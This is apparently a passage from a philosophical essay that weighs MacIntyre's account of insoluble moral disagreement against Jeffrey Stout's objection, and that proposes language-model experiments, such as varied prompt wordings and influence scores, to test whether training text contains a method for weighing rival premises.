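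Disagreement in older text would not by itself count against MacIntyre's account. Critics such as Timothy Chappell have pointed out that the assemblies of classical Athens and revolutionary France were full of moral conflict. MacIntyre replies that modern disputes are peculiar because the parties talk as if some impersonal standard could settle the matter, while plainly having no hope of changing one another's minds by argument. He now traces this to the loss of the idea that human beings have an end, a condition towards which their nature directs them. Meléndez likewise concludes that MacIntyre's real target is insoluble disagreement. A fair comparison would therefore give annotators moral disputes from several centuries, in modernised language so that they could not easily guess the dates. If premises lacked support and disputes ended in stalemate as often in the thirteenth century as in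 the twenty-first, MacIntyre's account would be in doubt. He accepts a test of this kind when he says that, if he is right, it should be possible to write a true history in which earlier moral argument was very different. Writing that history doesn't require a language model, and training-data attribution could add little to it.

Testing a model could give more direct evidence of whether modern text contains any way of weighing rival premises. Researchers could write a fifth wording of the house case that stresses both the promise and the right of ownership, then vary the order of the two considerations, the seriousness of the promise and the man's need for money. If the verdict depended mostly on which consideration came last, the model would have learned two premises and no way to compare them. If it changed sensibly with promise and need, and stayed stable under reordering, the training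 text would seem to contain a usable method of weighing, which MacIntyre says modern culture lacks. The researchers would also have to test the pretrained model, in case post-training had supplied the method. MacIntyre could still object that the weights, though consistent, might be arbitrary, but his case would be weaker.

### Stout's objection

Even if a model's moral language comes from mixed sources, that may not make it worse. The philosopher of religion Jeffrey Stout argued in *Ethics after Babel* (1988) that mixed moral language can work well. In a passage quoted in Rowland Jones's *Doing God in Public* (2011), Stout says that MacIntyre underestimates how much people in modern societies agree about the good, and overestimates how much agreement they need to reason together.

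Quirk's *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism* sets out the argument behind this, which starts from Donald Davidson's work on interpretation. To recognise that two people disagree about promises, an interpreter must take them to share many beliefs about promises. If they shared none, there would be no reason to think they were talking about the same thing. So deep moral disagreement presupposes common ground, and no dispute is hopeless in principle. Stout finds the common ground of liberal societies in a thin consensus of moral platitudes and the language of human rights. Where that consensus runs out, people can turn to what he calls moral bricolage, combining whatever pieces of moral thought they have to serve the purpose at hand. Alan Donagan's review in the London Review of Books quotes Stout's description of the social fabric as a "coat of many colours" in constant need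 of mending.

On this view, the forum reply that quotes Exodus and then gives practical advice about the house could be an example of good moral thinking. Stout also objects that MacIntyre treats society as an expression of Enlightenment philosophy gone wrong, according to *Reason Community and the Common Good* in the magazine Comment. If people's moral habits never depended on that philosophy, its failure need not have ruined them.

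MacIntyre's best reply is to accept the common ground and deny that it settles much. He grants, in the postscript to the second edition of *After Virtue*, that two traditions can only recognise each other as rivals if they share some features. Quirk develops the rest of the reply for him. Two people may both believe that one must not do evil to promote good, and still disagree about a terrorist attack on an unjust regime, because one of them denies that killing its passive supporters is evil. To resolve the dispute, they need either more specific principles or a shared skill in judging cases, and people acquire that skill through shared practices. In the house case, everyone accepts that promises matter and that owners may sell, but they may not agree on a more specific principle such as "a promise to a dying parent binds unless keeping it causes real hardship". Donagan, who writes as a Kantian,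 reaches a similar conclusion about abortion. He argues that some of the available moral principles contradict one another, so no position built from them can be supported by them all.

This reply is convincing for abortion and less so for promises. People who disagree about much else often agree that hardship can excuse breaking a promise and that the person to whom the promise was made can waive it. MacIntyre chose his examples from the most stubborn disputes of his time, and they may not be a fair sample of moral questions.

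Influence scores could provide some evidence. If bricolage works, passages that combine sources should tend to bring the two verdicts together. Suppose that such passages have a combined effect of −0.3 on the margin under wording A, where the model says "wrong", and +0.2 on the margin under wording B, where it says "permissible", narrowing the gap by 0.5. Single-source passages might widen it. But both margins would also move towards zero if the mixed passages merely taught the model to hedge. The fifth wording, which includes both considerations, would help distinguish these explanations, because only a model that had learned to reconcile the considerations should give a firm verdict there.

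### Why origin does not settle which verdict is right

Tracing a verdict to its source in the training data doesn't show whether the verdict is correct. A mapping onto sermons is therefore not a sound reason to dismiss the verdict "wrong", even for a reader who distrusts religion, and the same applies to "permissible" for a reader who distrusts lawyers. MacIntyre borrows an example from Gilbert Ryle in which an angry schoolmaster shouts "Seven times seven equals forty-nine!" at a boy who has made a mistake. The anger explains the shouting, but the arithmetic is still correct. Similarly, sermons might explain why a model condemns the sale, but whether the sale was wrong depends on the promise, the man's circumstances and the reasons on each side.

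MacIntyre may seem committed to denying this, since *After Virtue* uses history to criticise modern morality. William Frankena objected that MacIntyre gives the impression that historical inquiry can establish a philosophical point. He answers that history is relevant to justification, because one theory can prove superior to another only in an actual encounter between them. Newton's physics was rationally superior to its rivals because it solved problems that they could not make progress on by their own standards, and nobody can see this without knowing what the rivals were. MacIntyre thinks the same is true of moral traditions.

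Even if he is right, an influence score records the wrong kind of history, because it does not show whether the view in the sermon ever met a serious objection or how its defenders responded. A crude sermon that appears on ten thousand websites could easily have more influence than the best argument about promises. Someone who wanted to justify the verdict in MacIntyre's way would have to study the argument between the traditions.

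A verdict's origin affects how much the model's answer should count as evidence. If the model outputs "wrong" only because the question contains words like "covenant", its answer is no reason to believe that the sale was wrong, though it may have been. Likewise, if the model learned its view of deathbed promises from sermons like a preacher's own, its agreement with him is not independent support for that view, though he might take it as an impartial judgment.
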